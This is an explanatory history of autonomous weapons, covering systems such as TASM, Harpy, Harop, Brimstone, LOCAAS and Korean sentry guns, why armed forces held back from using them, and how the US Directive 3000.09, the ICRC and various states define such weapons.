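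*Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile family, describes how TASM searched for its target. The missile began to weave from side to side some distance short of the target's expected position. It listened for radar emissions from enemy ships and used its own radar to lock on to a target. It then approached just above the waves, sometimes climbing briefly for a better fix or turning to strike from an unexpected direction.

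*Army of None* calls TASM the first operational fully autonomous weapon, but that is debatable. Work dates the CAPTOR mine, which also picked its own targets, to 1979. TASM crews also usually had a particular ship in mind when they fired, which on paper resembles what US policy calls a semi-autonomous weapon. But the missile could not reliably distinguish that ship from a nearby merchant vessel, so it could hit a ship the crew had not chosen.

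Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". A wider search made the missile more likely to come across a merchant ship first. McGrath thought commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet navy, but were unlikely to approve a launch in a smaller conflict. He also worried about wasting missiles, because a missile fired into an area with no enemy ship was lost, and he might need it the next day.

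The Navy had early warning of both problems. GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, published in 1981, reported that tests and exercises in 1978 had shown that the fleet's ability to find, classify and target distant ships was seriously limited, with identification especially weak. Each TASM would cost about $4.4 million, including its share of the programme's costs, compared with $886,000 for a Harpoon, and the Navy planned to buy far fewer TASMs than it had estimated it needed. GAO also found that nobody had ever officially approved the need for the missile, and judged that the threat it was meant to counter was relatively low.

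The Navy retired TASM in the early 1990s without ever having fired it in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that the fleet could not identify ships at several hundred miles, and that a subsonic missile gave them too long to move. Air Power Australia's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Variants* (2005) instead cites the collapse of the Soviet navy as a global force, after which the Americans rebuilt much of the TASM stock as land-attack missiles. The two explanations are compatible, because poor identification had left the missile suited only to a naval war with the Soviet Union, which was no longer likely after 1991.

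Scharre asked McGrath what feature he would most want in a future missile, and McGrath chose a datalink over more autonomy. The Navy has since moved in that direction. Tomahawks that entered service in 2004 have a satellite link that lets a crew redirect them in flight, and a newer version, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, adds a seeker for moving ships. If the link is working, a crew can send the missile the target ship's latest position, which shrinks the area it has to search. The Maritime Strike Tomahawk had no operational tests in fiscal year 2024, according to *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

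### Harpy

Israel's Harpy was designed for an easier target, radar. During the 1982 Lebanon war, Israeli forces destroyed Syrian air defences with decoy drones and radar-homing missiles. The decoys prompted crews to switch on their radars, which gave the missiles a signal to follow. Harpy combined the two roles in one aircraft that could wait over the battlefield and carry its own warhead. Israel Aerospace Industries first tested it in 1989, using designs it had bought from Kentron, a South African company.

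Before launch, the crew programs the drone with the area to search and the types of radar to attack. A booster pushes it out of a canister, its wings unfold, and it flies to the area along a preset route or by satellite navigation. There it switches on a receiver that picks up radar emissions. Its computer can identify the type of radar by comparing each signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse spacing with a stored library. If more than one signal matches, the drone may follow programmed priorities, moving to secondary targets if it cannot find the preferred ones. It then dives at the source and explodes.

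Radar crews usually defend against such a weapon by switching off the radar. If they do this during the dive, a Harpy can reportedly pull out and resume circling until the radar comes on again. A Harpy that never finds a target destroys itself.

*Army of None* compares the Harpy with the HARM, the American missile that an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar in 2003. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and covers a little over 90 kilometres, so its user must know of a radar before firing. A Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres. Both home in on the same kind of signal, and nothing suggests that the Harpy's software is more sophisticated. But Scharre argues that "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon", so he classes the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous.

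Defenders can outlast a HARM by keeping their radar off for a few minutes, but the Harpy's longer flight means they must keep it off for hours, and for up to nine hours against a later version, the Harpy NG. Enemy aircraft can fly past while the radar is off, so the Harpy may do its job without hitting anything. As Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* points out, a weapon with that much time can also look for air defence sites that nobody had located beforehand.

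A radar signal is also a better target profile than most. Cars and merchant ships do not emit the signals of a missile battery's fire-control radar, so a well-chosen library excludes nearly everything civilian. But the signal identifies only the type of equipment, not its owner, which is a problem if both sides have bought the same radar. It also doesn't show what is next to the antenna. A Harpy could have attacked the friendly Patriot radar in 2003 only if its library included Patriot, as it might have if its users expected an enemy with Patriots.

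### China's Harpys

According to *Army of None*, Israel sold the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China reportedly copied it. China paid about $55 million for its Harpys in 1994. Ten years later it sent the drones back to Israel for an upgrade. The United States objected and wanted Israel to keep them, fearing that China would use them against Taiwanese and American forces in a war over Taiwan.

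Israel replied that the United States had no say over the Harpy because it was an Israeli design with no American parts. In 2005 Israel reportedly returned the drones without the upgrade, and Washington suspended Israel from parts of the F-35 fighter programme for several months. The dispute seems to have been entirely about who would own an effective weapon. None of the main public objections concerned the Harpy's ability to select its own targets, although the Taiwan Strait, where it might have been used, was one of the most dangerous places in the world for an unintended attack.

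### Harop

The Harpy's successor, the Harop, can also attack radars by itself, but its daylight and infrared cameras and datalink let an operator view the area, choose a target and send the drone into a dive. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, then order the drone to resume circling or destroy itself. Some weapons of this type can also fly home. The fully autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences.

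The Harop's camera and human operator are a safety feature that the Harpy lacks, but they also let the Harop attack many more kinds of target. The Harpy finds targets by their radar signals, so it would miss a parked gun or a truck. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including artillery, air defence systems, a runway and a bus carrying volunteers to the fighting. Azerbaijani forces reportedly kept an operator in control for these attacks.

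Critics of sensor-fuzed munitions warn that a sensor may mistake a bus for a military vehicle. In the Harop strike, a person apparently looked at a bus, judged that the people in it were fighters, and attacked it. That judgement depended on who the passengers were, which no sensor on the Harop could have measured. An operator in the loop can decide not to attack a civilian bus, but can also attack things that no sensible target profile would include.

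Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator's approval before they strike, and links this to the number and variety of civilians and civilian objects on land. That is plausible, but radar batteries are usually on land too. They differ from other targets there because a machine can recognise them without a picture.

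### Brimstone

Britain's Brimstone missile is designed to destroy armoured vehicles. Like TASM, it can fly to an area and find a target there. Its radar uses waves about three millimetres long, short enough to show some of an object's shape, and its computer compares the result with the stored signature of an armoured vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it can reject cars, buses and buildings. When an aircraft fires several at once, the missiles can divide up the targets so they do not all hit the same one.

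Nobody can call the missile back once it is searching by radar, so the main safeguard is that the aircrew define the area in which it may attack. They must first assess whether friendly forces or civilians are likely to be there. They can also set a minimum flight time, which stops the missile from attacking anything on the way, including their own side's tanks. If it crosses the area without finding a matching target, it destroys itself. These limits suited the battle Britain originally had in mind, with a column of enemy tanks on one side of a line and friendly troops on the other.

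In Afghanistan, the Taliban had no tank columns, so a missile that accepted only armoured vehicles had almost nothing to attack. Fighters travelled on foot, on motorcycles and in pickup trucks, as civilians did. Loosening the target profile to include pickups would have made it match much of the civilian traffic. Britain instead added a laser seeker, producing the Dual-Mode Brimstone. Someone in the aircraft or on the ground keeps a laser beam on one chosen vehicle, and the missile homes in on the reflection. Rules of engagement were probably another reason for this choice, since crews there generally had to identify a target positively before attacking it.

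The Dual-Mode Brimstone added laser guidance and kept the radar mode. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen considered it the only operational guided missile able to select its own targets. It is therefore a poor example of an armed force giving up autonomy altogether, since Britain kept that capability for one kind of war and bought laser guidance as an alternative for another.

Norway's Naval Strike Missile shows how the TASM idea might work with better identification. Its operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models. The missile's infrared seeker looks for matching features to determine a ship's class. Kongsberg, the manufacturer, puts the probability of an inadvertent attack on a civilian ship at close to zero. Kongsberg has a commercial interest in that claim, but the method should be much better than TASM's at distinguishing a frigate from a tanker.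 It is unclear how much control people keep over the missile after launch.

### LOCAAS

The US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small winged munition with a jet engine. It would have searched for vehicles by their shape. Its seeker swept a laser over the ground and timed the reflections to measure the distance to each point, building a three-dimensional picture. This picture was much more informative than heat alone, because the computer could compare an object's length, height and outline with stored models.

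According to Work, the Air Force developed LOCAAS after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, whose crews fired and then quickly hid. *Army of None* says it was meant to find tanks, and a library of target shapes could hold both. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles (160 square kilometres), more than 2,000 times the area covered by the discs of one CBU-97.

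The size of the area matters because, as with Patriot in 2003, rare errors add up when the computer examines many objects. Software that is acceptable in the CBU-97 could therefore be reckless to use in the drone. Suppose there are ten civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the computer mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher. If the drone searched the whole 160 square kilometres, it would examine 1,600 civilian vehicles and produce 1.6 false matches on average. The CBU-97's area would contain less than one vehicle on average, and the chance of a false match would be about 1 in 1,400.

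LOCAAS worked in tests, but the United States ended the programme in 2007 without fielding it. Work, who later served as US deputy secretary of defense, says Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially when the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A datalink would have let an operator check the target, but it would also have raised the price, and an enemy could have jammed it. Work supports this account with a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The directive may express the same concern, but it cannot have caused the cancellation because it came five years later.

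Work also has a reason to emphasise this explanation, because his paper presents LOCAAS as proof that the US military scraps weapons it cannot use responsibly. Boulanin and Verbruggen list technical problems and cost alongside the controversy over autonomous targeting, and say the Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. They explain the cancellation of German and British projects in much the same way, but their specific evidence is about the US Air Force.

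### Sentry guns in Korea and Israel

A sentry gun stays in one place and searches the ground in front of it. Its target profile is a human being, unlike those of all the weapons described so far except the anti-personnel mine. South Korea began funding the best-known sentry gun, the SGR-A1, in 2003 to take over some guard duty along its border with North Korea. Samsung Techwin and Korea University led the work and had prototypes by 2006.

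The SGR-A1 combined cameras, a heat sensor and a laser rangefinder with a machine gun. It could detect a person at up to four kilometres by day and about two at night, ask for a password through a loudspeaker, and process the spoken answer. Without a correct answer, the possible responses were an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. Like other sentry guns, it recognised people mainly by heat and movement, which do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The designers assumed that anyone in the demilitarised zone was an enemy. But a North Korean soldier trying to defect would match the same profile, so the system's reported ability to recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender was important.

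Accounts differ on whether the gun could fire by itself. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode", and several news organisations repeated the claim. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Boulanin and Verbruggen's description is closer to Samsung's. They report that the system alerts an operator, who takes control, issues a warning and decides whether to shoot. They also report that each gun needs at least an operator and a commander.

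Samsung had an interest in denying that it had built a killer robot, and outsiders could not check because the programme was secret. Both statements could also be true if the design allowed automatic fire and the version the army received did not. The public evidence suggests that the gun could have fired by itself with fairly small changes, but it does not show that any army used it that way. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that the South Korean army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq, while reports differ on its use on the border with North Korea.

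The record is clearer for the Super aEgis II, a larger gun from another South Korean company, DODAAM. It could detect a person at three kilometres by day and 2.2 at night, and DODAAM originally built it to carry out every step by itself, including firing. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company then offered three modes: one that requires an operator to enter a password and give the command to fire, one in which the gun fires under supervision, and one without supervision. DODAAM says that all its customers chose the password mode. They reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites.

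Israel placed remote-controlled guns called Sentry Tech along the border with Gaza in 2007. They too reportedly only alert an operator, who uses cameras to assess the detected person and decides whether to fire. According to press reports at the time, the Israeli army hoped eventually to automate the whole sequence, but would keep a person in the loop until commanders were comfortable with the system.

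The strongest argument for automatic fire is speed, but it does not apply to these guns. A person takes about 26 minutes to cover 2.2 kilometres walking at five kilometres per hour, and about ten minutes running. That gives an operator time to look, issue a warning, wait for a reaction and call a superior, whereas a Phalanx crew facing a supersonic missile has seconds. On ordinary guard duty, automatic fire would save a few soldiers' wages but risk killing civilians, such as farmers. It might still help if many people attacked at once or an enemy cut the cable to the control room.

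Boulanin and Verbruggen note that lawyers disagree about whether the unsupervised mode would be legal. Some argue that a gun that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers could never lawfully fire by itself. Others would allow it where there is good reason to expect no civilians, as in the demilitarised zone. On the second view, lawful use depends entirely on the choice of location, as it does with Brimstone's search area.

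### Why armed forces held back

*Army of None* says the technology for simple weapons of this kind has existed for decades, but it counted only one in use in 2018. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen had found four operational loitering munitions, all Israeli, but their count included the Harop and others with an optional autonomous mode.

| Weapon | What it searches for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
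| TASM | Ships | The US Navy withdrew it in the early 1990s |
| Harpy | Active radars | Israel kept it and exported it |
| Harop | Radars, or whatever an operator picks out on camera | Azerbaijan reportedly used it with an operator in control |
| Brimstone | Armoured vehicles | Britain kept the radar mode and added a laser |
| LOCAAS | Vehicles, by shape | The United States cancelled it |
| Super aEgis II | People | Customers chose to require an operator's command |

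Cost explains part of this. A commander with a few expensive missiles will not want to send one to an area that may be empty, as McGrath said of TASM. But a Harpy is also lost if it finds nothing, and several countries bought it anyway. Cost is an even weaker explanation for the sentry guns, because a burst of machine-gun fire is cheap and a human operator adds expense.

Distrust fits more of the cases. DODAAM's customers feared mistakes, the US Air Force reportedly disliked giving up control, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that some officers see certain kinds of autonomy as a threat to their profession. But the distrust itself needs explaining. Armed forces that refused to let a machine select a vehicle or a person as a target were willing to let one select an incoming missile, so they cannot have objected to all target selection by machines.

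How easily a sensor can identify the target best explains which weapons militaries accepted without an operator. Harpy looks for radar signals that almost no civilian equipment emits, and its users accepted it without an operator. Ships, vehicles and people are harder to identify because military and civilian ones resemble each other and often share the same space. Brimstone also fits this explanation. Britain kept its radar mode, which works without an operator, for tank battles, and wanted laser guidance where the enemy drove ordinary trucks. Tacit Rainbow, an anti-radar weapon much like Harpy, is an exception because the United States cancelled it during development. But one cancellation is weak evidence, since weapons programmes often end for reasons of money or engineering.

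Rules of engagement are harder to assess because armed forces seldom publish them. Watts and Bode caution in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions* that public information about what a weapon can do must be weighed against uncertainty about the rules for using it. If a Harop has an autonomous mode, its operators may never use it, or may use it routinely in attacks that nobody reports. Where there is testimony, as with TASM, the rules seem to reflect the difficulty of identifying targets. Commanders would have withheld permission to use TASM because it might hit a merchant ship.

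The spread of datalinks also made restraint easier. A German submarine crew in the Second World War could not steer a Wren torpedo after launch, and TASM's users had much the same problem. Later, a Harop operator could watch the target almost until impact. Some early autonomy therefore substituted for a missing radio link, and armed forces often preferred the link once it was available.

If that is right, the restraint may not last, because its causes are not permanent. A drone that can return to base removes McGrath's worry about wasted missiles. Identification is also improving, because a munition can now carry an image classifier trained on pictures of a particular kind of tank. An enemy can also jam a datalink, and Scharre noted in 2018 that engineers were already having to decide what an armed drone should do when it loses contact: fly home, attack only fixed targets that people had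 approved before launch, or keep searching by itself.

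## The first official definitions and surveys, 2012 to 2019

For decades, armed forces decided weapon by weapon how much a machine could do alone. The US Navy never fired TASM in combat, the Air Force abandoned LOCAAS, and DODAAM put a password on its sentry gun because customers wanted safeguards. In November 2012, two organisations proposed general rules. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", while the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out how officials should approve them.

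Human Rights Watch wrote its report with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. The report sorted armed robots by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop. It wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as robots that choose targets and use force with no human input, or with supervision too limited to matter. It described Phalanx and similar guns as a step towards such weapons rather than examples of them. Phalanx comes close to meeting the report's definition, though, because an operator may have only five seconds to stop an engagement.

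### Directive 3000.09

The US directive classifies weapons by what a person still has to do after switching them on. It calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, the weapon can "select and engage targets" with no more action from an operator. Supervised weapons, which need no operator action to fire but which an operator can override, also count. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

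This definition does not depend on how sophisticated the machine is. Phalanx in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even though it runs on 1970s logic, while a modern missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous.

The definition is harder to apply to munitions that find their target after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will encounter only targets a person has selected. A CBU-97 might or might not qualify depending on what the pilot has seen, but officials have to classify it before they know how crews will use it. The phrase "specific target groups" can also be read broadly. If "the tanks in that valley" is a specific group, many weapons that search an area would count as semi-autonomous.

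Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, found a more basic problem in the word "select". "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from technology. If selecting does not include detecting, a reader might assume that a person has already found the target, and the definition would cover much less of what the machine does.

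The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, or cyber tools. It excludes mines by name, even though some would otherwise meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. A CAPTOR mine, for example, selects and engages a submarine with no further human action.

Weapons that the directive covers may need a senior review in addition to the Pentagon's normal procedures. Under the current text, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

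Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against very fast or numerous attacks, as long as the weapons do not select people as targets. Jammers and other weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. The defensive exemption closely fits Phalanx and C-RAM, and it seems to cover the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot too. A Harpy or an unsupervised Super aEgis II would need approval.

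The Pentagon thus exempted the weapons with which it had the most experience, including Patriot, which had the worst record of fratricide. The condition about not targeting people would not have helped in 2003, because Patriot's computer misidentified a crewed jet as a missile. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and operators must receive training and have a display they can readily understand. Hawley had criticised the Army's handling of Patriot on nearly all of these points.

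The directive's central requirement is that every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018 the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander's decision about where, when and why to use the weapon can be enough, even if no operator controls each shot.

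The directive prohibits no type of weapon, but many people inside and outside the Defense Department mistook it for a ban, according to Lawfare, a US national security law site. A former official whose Pentagon office later rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that campaigners imagined a basement full of killer robots, while many people in the Pentagon thought such weapons were forbidden.

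In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, which meant that the main US safeguard on autonomous weapons had gone untested for seven years. The news site suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or officials had waived it. The first explanation is plausible because the exemptions covered most of what the US military already used.

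### The revision of 2023 and the order of 2026

The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Its core stayed the same, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a department news article that attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. Some of the old text was out of date. One of the under secretary posts it mentioned no longer existed, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

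The new text calls supervised weapons "operator-supervised" instead of "human-supervised", names the current approving officials and creates a working group to support their reviews. It also deals more directly with artificial intelligence. Any use of AI must follow the department's ethical principles, and people must be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again.

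The defensive exemption now also covers supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. This weakens one reason for treating Phalanx as a special case. Scharre and Horowitz gave weight to the crew being close enough to disable a malfunctioning gun by hand. An uncrewed vessel has no one aboard to do that, so supervision would depend on a radio link.

The 2023 text of the directive is still in force in late 2026 and applies until a new edition replaces it. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* required the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

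The order led to a dispute about how much to rewrite. Shanahan, a veteran of such debates, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a thorough overhaul. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also preferred an update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued for a larger change that would define the whole chain of software and sensors leading to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Senator Gallego (2026) worried in a letter to the secretary that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

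Congress may settle part of this. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). To make "appropriate levels of human judgment" specific, a phrase that had never been clearly defined, the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, whereas in 1991 the Army had only anecdotal reports of Patriot's near misses. But the draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

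### Definitions by function

The definition the ICRC used in 2016 covers any weapon with "autonomy in its critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC specifies that selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and that attacking includes using force to neutralise, damage or destroy. This detail removes the ambiguity that Roff found in the American text.

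The ICRC's definition is close to the American one, and both cover many existing weapons. The main difference is that the ICRC makes no exception for mines. It chose a broad definition, arguing that counting some existing weapons as autonomous would let states study what makes them acceptable or unacceptable and apply the findings to new weapons.

Other governments added conditions that include some older weapons and exclude others. The Netherlands (2017) defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching criteria set in advance, after a person has deployed it knowing that the attack "cannot be stopped by human intervention". This definition excludes Phalanx, because its operator can stop an engagement, but seems to include the discs of a CBU-97.

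The same year, Norway described fully autonomous weapons as ones that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator intervening, but it excluded existing "highly automatic" weapons that work within tight limits of space and time. This exception would probably cover a sensor-fuzed munition but might not cover a Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours. Norway gave no figure for those limits.

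### Definitions of future weapons

Britain defined autonomy much more narrowly. From at least 2011, its Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. Williams used the same wording to distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones. In a 2016 statement to the Geneva talks, Britain added that such a system would understand what a commander wanted and why, and "would not merely follow a pattern of rules within defined parameters".

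This test depends on how sophisticated the machine is. Brimstone's radar mode picks out tanks by itself but cannot understand anyone's intent, so it was not autonomous under the British definition. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a paper from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, likened the ability to understand intent to general AI and described the American definition as more realistic.

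A House of Lords committee called Britain "out of step" with its partners, which defined autonomous weapons by what people did rather than what the machine understood. The group Article 36 criticized Britain more sharply, noting that its statement that it had no plans to develop or acquire autonomous weapons could sound progressive without constraining anything it built. Britain later adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which refers to "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness", without formally dropping its own.

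"Understanding" is a poor test for a legal category, though one could defend the British wording as an attempt to reserve the word "autonomous" for something new. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thought AI very unlikely ever to have the required understanding. By 2026, AI agents could turn a broad written instruction into a plan and carry it out, but a weapons inspector could hardly determine whether they understood the instruction.

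France defined lethal autonomous weapon systems as "future systems" and told the Geneva talks in 2016 that "they do not currently exist". Its definition required a "total absence of human supervision", with no link of any kind to the chain of command. France also argued that battlefields, and cities in particular, are too varied for programmers to foresee every situation, so these weapons would have to learn in order to obey the law of war in all of them. Because a weapon that learned might come to select targets by criteria nobody had programmed, France concluded that it would be unpredictable.

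The argument works for a weapon that is meant to go anywhere, but not for one that people confine to a place where simple rules are good enough. A Harpy has no link to its users after launch and selects radars by itself, so it meets much of the French description without any learning. France's statement that no such weapons exist also rules out counterexamples in advance, as does Scharre and Horowitz's premise that autonomous weapons mostly lie in the future.

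China's position paper of 2018 lists five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates with an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by interacting with its environment, and can expand its functions beyond human expectations.

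The definition appears to require all five characteristics, and no weapon described so far has them all. The fourth is the oddest, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on weapons that meet the Chinese definition would mostly prohibit what is already illegal. The ban would also exclude any weapon with a working off switch. In 2011, China's armed forces had used a far broader definition, "a weapon that utilizes AI to automatically pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets". That definition doesn't require that the weapon be impossible to stop or able to learn.

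In papers for the Geneva talks, Russia described LAWS as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat or support missions with no involvement of an operator. The phrase "other than ordnance" excludes many of the older weapons that search for targets, because they are munitions. Sensor-fuzed shells, homing torpedoes and Brimstone would all fall outside the definition, and a Harpy probably would too. Russia also opposed a preventive ban, arguing that LAWS were a wide and complex class that people understood only roughly.

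### Why the threshold matters

Applied to three older weapons, these definitions give very different results.

| Definition | What it mainly turns on | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Anti-personnel mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | What people must do after activation | Yes, as a supervised weapon | Yes | Excluded by name |
| ICRC | The function the machine performs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
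| Netherlands | Whether anyone can stop the attack | No | Yes | Probably |
| Britain, until it changed its test | The machine's understanding | No | No | No |
| France | Absence of supervision, and probably learning | No | No | No |
| China | Learning, and no way to stop it | No | No | No |
| Russia | Absence of an operator, in something other than a munition | No | Probably not | No |

A mine falls outside the Chinese definition only because it does not learn. It is lethal, needs no human intervention, usually cannot be stopped once it is laid, and explodes under anyone heavy enough to set it off.

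If the threshold for calling a weapon autonomous is high, a government can support a ban without giving up any weapons. China backed a ban on the use of LAWS but defined them so narrowly that the ban would not affect its arsenal. With a low threshold, a ban would cover weapons that many countries already have. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences in 2017, so a treaty banning everything the ICRC calls autonomous would require nearly half the world's states to remove these defences from their ships and bases.

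This problem is less serious than it looks, because defining a weapon does not require banning it. The ICRC uses its definition to identify what states should examine, and the Pentagon uses its own to decide which weapons need a review. A treaty could likewise define autonomous weapons broadly, forbid some of them and regulate the rest. In 2017, some delegates in Geneva recognised this and encouraged states to develop a working definition that would not prejudge which weapons they might later regulate. Others thought it was too early, or unhelpful, to define anything.

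The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that drafts texts on LAWS by consensus, slowly moved towards definitions based on function. In 2018 it noted that a purely technical threshold would be hard to set, because autonomy is a spectrum and understanding of it shifts as technology advances. In 2019 it agreed that autonomous functions in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" were among the essential characteristics of the weapons it was discussing. That wording was closer to the American and ICRC approaches than to the British one. But the group also listed learning-related features as possible characteristics and did not settle on a definition.

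### Twelve definitions compared

Taddeo and Blanchard collected 12 definitions from states, NATO and the ICRC, published between 2012 and 2020, and identified four recurring elements: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of use. Only France and China mentioned learning. The Canadian, German, Israeli and British definitions stated no purpose, while the French and Chinese definitions specified lethal force. Thirty states had endorsed a ban by August 2020, but without a common definition it was unclear what the ban would cover.

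Their strongest point is that autonomy and human control are different things. Germany described LAWS as completely excluding people from decisions about their use, and France treated an autonomous weapon as one that nobody supervises. But a machine that can work alone may still have a person watching it who can stop it, as Phalanx does. If a definition merges autonomy and human control, a government can take a weapon out of the category by adding a supervisor, even one with no time to act.

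They also criticised the American and ICRC definitions for leaving out the ability to adapt, which makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict and to review before use. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is not exactly the one that lawyers and engineers approved. The concern is sound, but it is a better reason to write special rules for learning weapons than to include learning in the definition. The Pentagon's 2023 requirement to retest a changed weapon is one such rule.

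Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition covers an artificial agent that people deploy to apply physical force. The agent must be able to change its internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention, and to "identify, select or attack" a target by itself. It does not have to learn, so software with fixed rules qualifies and Phalanx would presumably count. The definition excludes landmines, which Taddeo and Blanchard regard as merely reacting to a trigger.

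They call this definition value-neutral, which is doubtful. The word "or" brings in many guided missiles that only attack a target a pilot has chosen, whereas the ICRC requires a weapon to both select and attack. The definition also excludes mines, as the United States does, although mine victims did the most to persuade states that weapons of this kind need rules. Any definition will favour somebody, and a United Nations research institute that they quote had already warned that "political and strategic motivations" would drive the argument over definitions.

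### Counting the weapons

While diplomats argued over definitions, two groups of researchers tried to establish which weapons already had autonomous functions. In September 2016 Roff published a dataset of more than 250 deployed weapons. Roff recorded which functions each weapon could perform without a person, grouped under self-mobility, self-direction and self-determination, but did not classify whole weapons as autonomous or non-autonomous. Readers could therefore apply any definition to the same records without first agreeing on a threshold for autonomy. The dataset also showed how a missile might be highly automated in steering towards a target but hardly automated in choosing one.

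Boulanin and Verbruggen took a similar approach in their 2017 SIPRI survey, which four European foreign ministries paid for. They gathered data on military systems in service or under development in 12 countries, including the largest arms producers. Their sources included industry guides, interviews, press reports and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what they found. By April 2017 they had recorded 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear.

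Autonomy was most common in movement, where 277 systems could steer themselves in some way. In targeting, it supported at least one step in 154 systems:

| What the system does with a target it has recognised | Number |
|---|---|
| Can engage without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Leaves the decision to engage to an operator | 50 |
| Advises an operator, but may also be able to engage by itself | 31 |
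| Passes the information on, generally because it carries no weapon | 24 |
| Total | 154 |

Between 49 and 80 of the systems could therefore fire by themselves, depending on how many of the unclear cases could. Most of the 49 were defensive.

Air defence weapons were by far the most widespread. Automatic ones were found in 89 countries, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. The United States had produced 11 different systems and Russia eight. The oldest model still in use was the Soviet S-75 Dvina, from 1957, but the operating principle dated from the Mark 56, which American engineers invented during the Second World War. Britain's Rapier launched a missile six seconds after detecting a target.

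There were 17 models of active protection system, which shoots down missiles and rockets aimed at an armoured vehicle. Seven were in use, three were in development, six had never been acquired by any armed force, and one had been retired. All 17 could carry out a whole engagement without human involvement, because a person could not react in time. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is fired from at least 400 metres away. The United States pioneered the technology but had not fielded any by 2017, partly because the interceptors could hurt civilians and friendly troops near the vehicle.

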